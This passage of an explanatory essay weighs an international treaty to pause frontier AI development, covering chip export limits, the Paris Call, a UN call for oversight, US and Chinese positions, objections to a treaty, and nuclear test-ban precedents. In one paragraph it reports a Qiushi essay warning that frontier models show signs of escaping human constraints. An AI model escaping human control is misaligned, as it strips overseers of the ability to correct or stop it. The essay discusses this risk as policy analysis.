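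Barnett's advice to limit exports of chip-making equipment could backfire, though. The limits keep production in a few places, but they give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors can't see. Barnett also admits that nobody can tell how far production can spread before it is too late to act, so governments might not recognise their last chance.

### Where governments stand

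No major government has proposed an international pause. The Paris Call, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, mostly concerns testing and warnings. Developers who signed promised to disclose known risks, let independent experts test their models and include ways to interrupt them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. These measures would be useful in a stricter agreement, but Macron's office announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

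Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Guterres, whose term ends in December, said the aim was "not to stop innovation". Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call. He also suggested making its principles a condition of market access, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. That could give companies a strong reason to comply, since few would want to lose European customers.

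The American government still prefers voluntary rules. In September Trump brought together AI executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

Chinese warnings about AI have grown stronger. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China's planning agency also promised faster legislation and safety standards. Bessent has flatly claimed that China would not pause. These statements do not commit China to slowing down, but they make his claim harder to defend without first asking China.

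### Objections to a treaty

The most common objection is that someone will cheat or stay out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up, so the two would have to bring in or restrain everyone else. Chips are easier to find than germs, so cheating would probably be harder than it was for the Soviet Union, which hid a biological weapons programme in the 1970s. But a single hidden AI project might be enough to let a country dominate the world, which the Soviet programme did not do.

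A treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments could decide what everyone else may build, know where nearly all the chips are and question researchers about their work. Smaller countries already complain that nuclear rules divide the world into countries with bombs and countries without. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious reply, but a government could still use a list of AI researchers and a record of everyone's computing to silence critics, and it might keep both after the danger had passed.

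The benefits people would lose depend on the plan. The draft treaty would preserve today's AI and make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, but it could delay for decades any cures that need more general systems. Plan A would delay much less. The economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Few people would experience that as a slowdown. Plan A would satisfy some people who object to AI because it is dangerous, but Wendell Berry would presumably find it appalling even if it worked.

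### What opposition at home can add

Campaigners can't inspect a Chinese data centre, but they can influence how much their own leaders fear losing control or value winning. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that could move a government from racing regardless of what its rival does to pausing if its rival pauses. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for help building the means to pause in this way.

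Nuclear testing offers a precedent. In the 1950s, parents learned that radioactive fallout was getting into milk and children's teeth, and protests spread across many countries. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives these campaigns much of the credit for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water. The treaty addressed the public's concern about fallout, but it allowed underground tests, which the governments used to keep improving their bombs. The United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests underground.

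Opposition in only one country could make an agreement more or less likely. If American opponents of AI slowed their own companies and China caught up, China would have less to gain from racing during a US pause, according to Roussel and colleagues' model. But in Gan's model, closely matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too fast for an agreement at the inspection costs Gan assumes.

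People inside a country can also expose cheating, as Pasechnik did. American residents, journalists and employees already reveal a lot about where companies build data centres and what their models do. Fewer people in China could safely do this, so the American government would have to rely more on formal inspections than the Chinese government would.

An American president would also need lasting support at home. The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and a later president may be able to leave it without the Senate's consent. In 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating, Trump withdrew from a 1987 treaty that had eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles.
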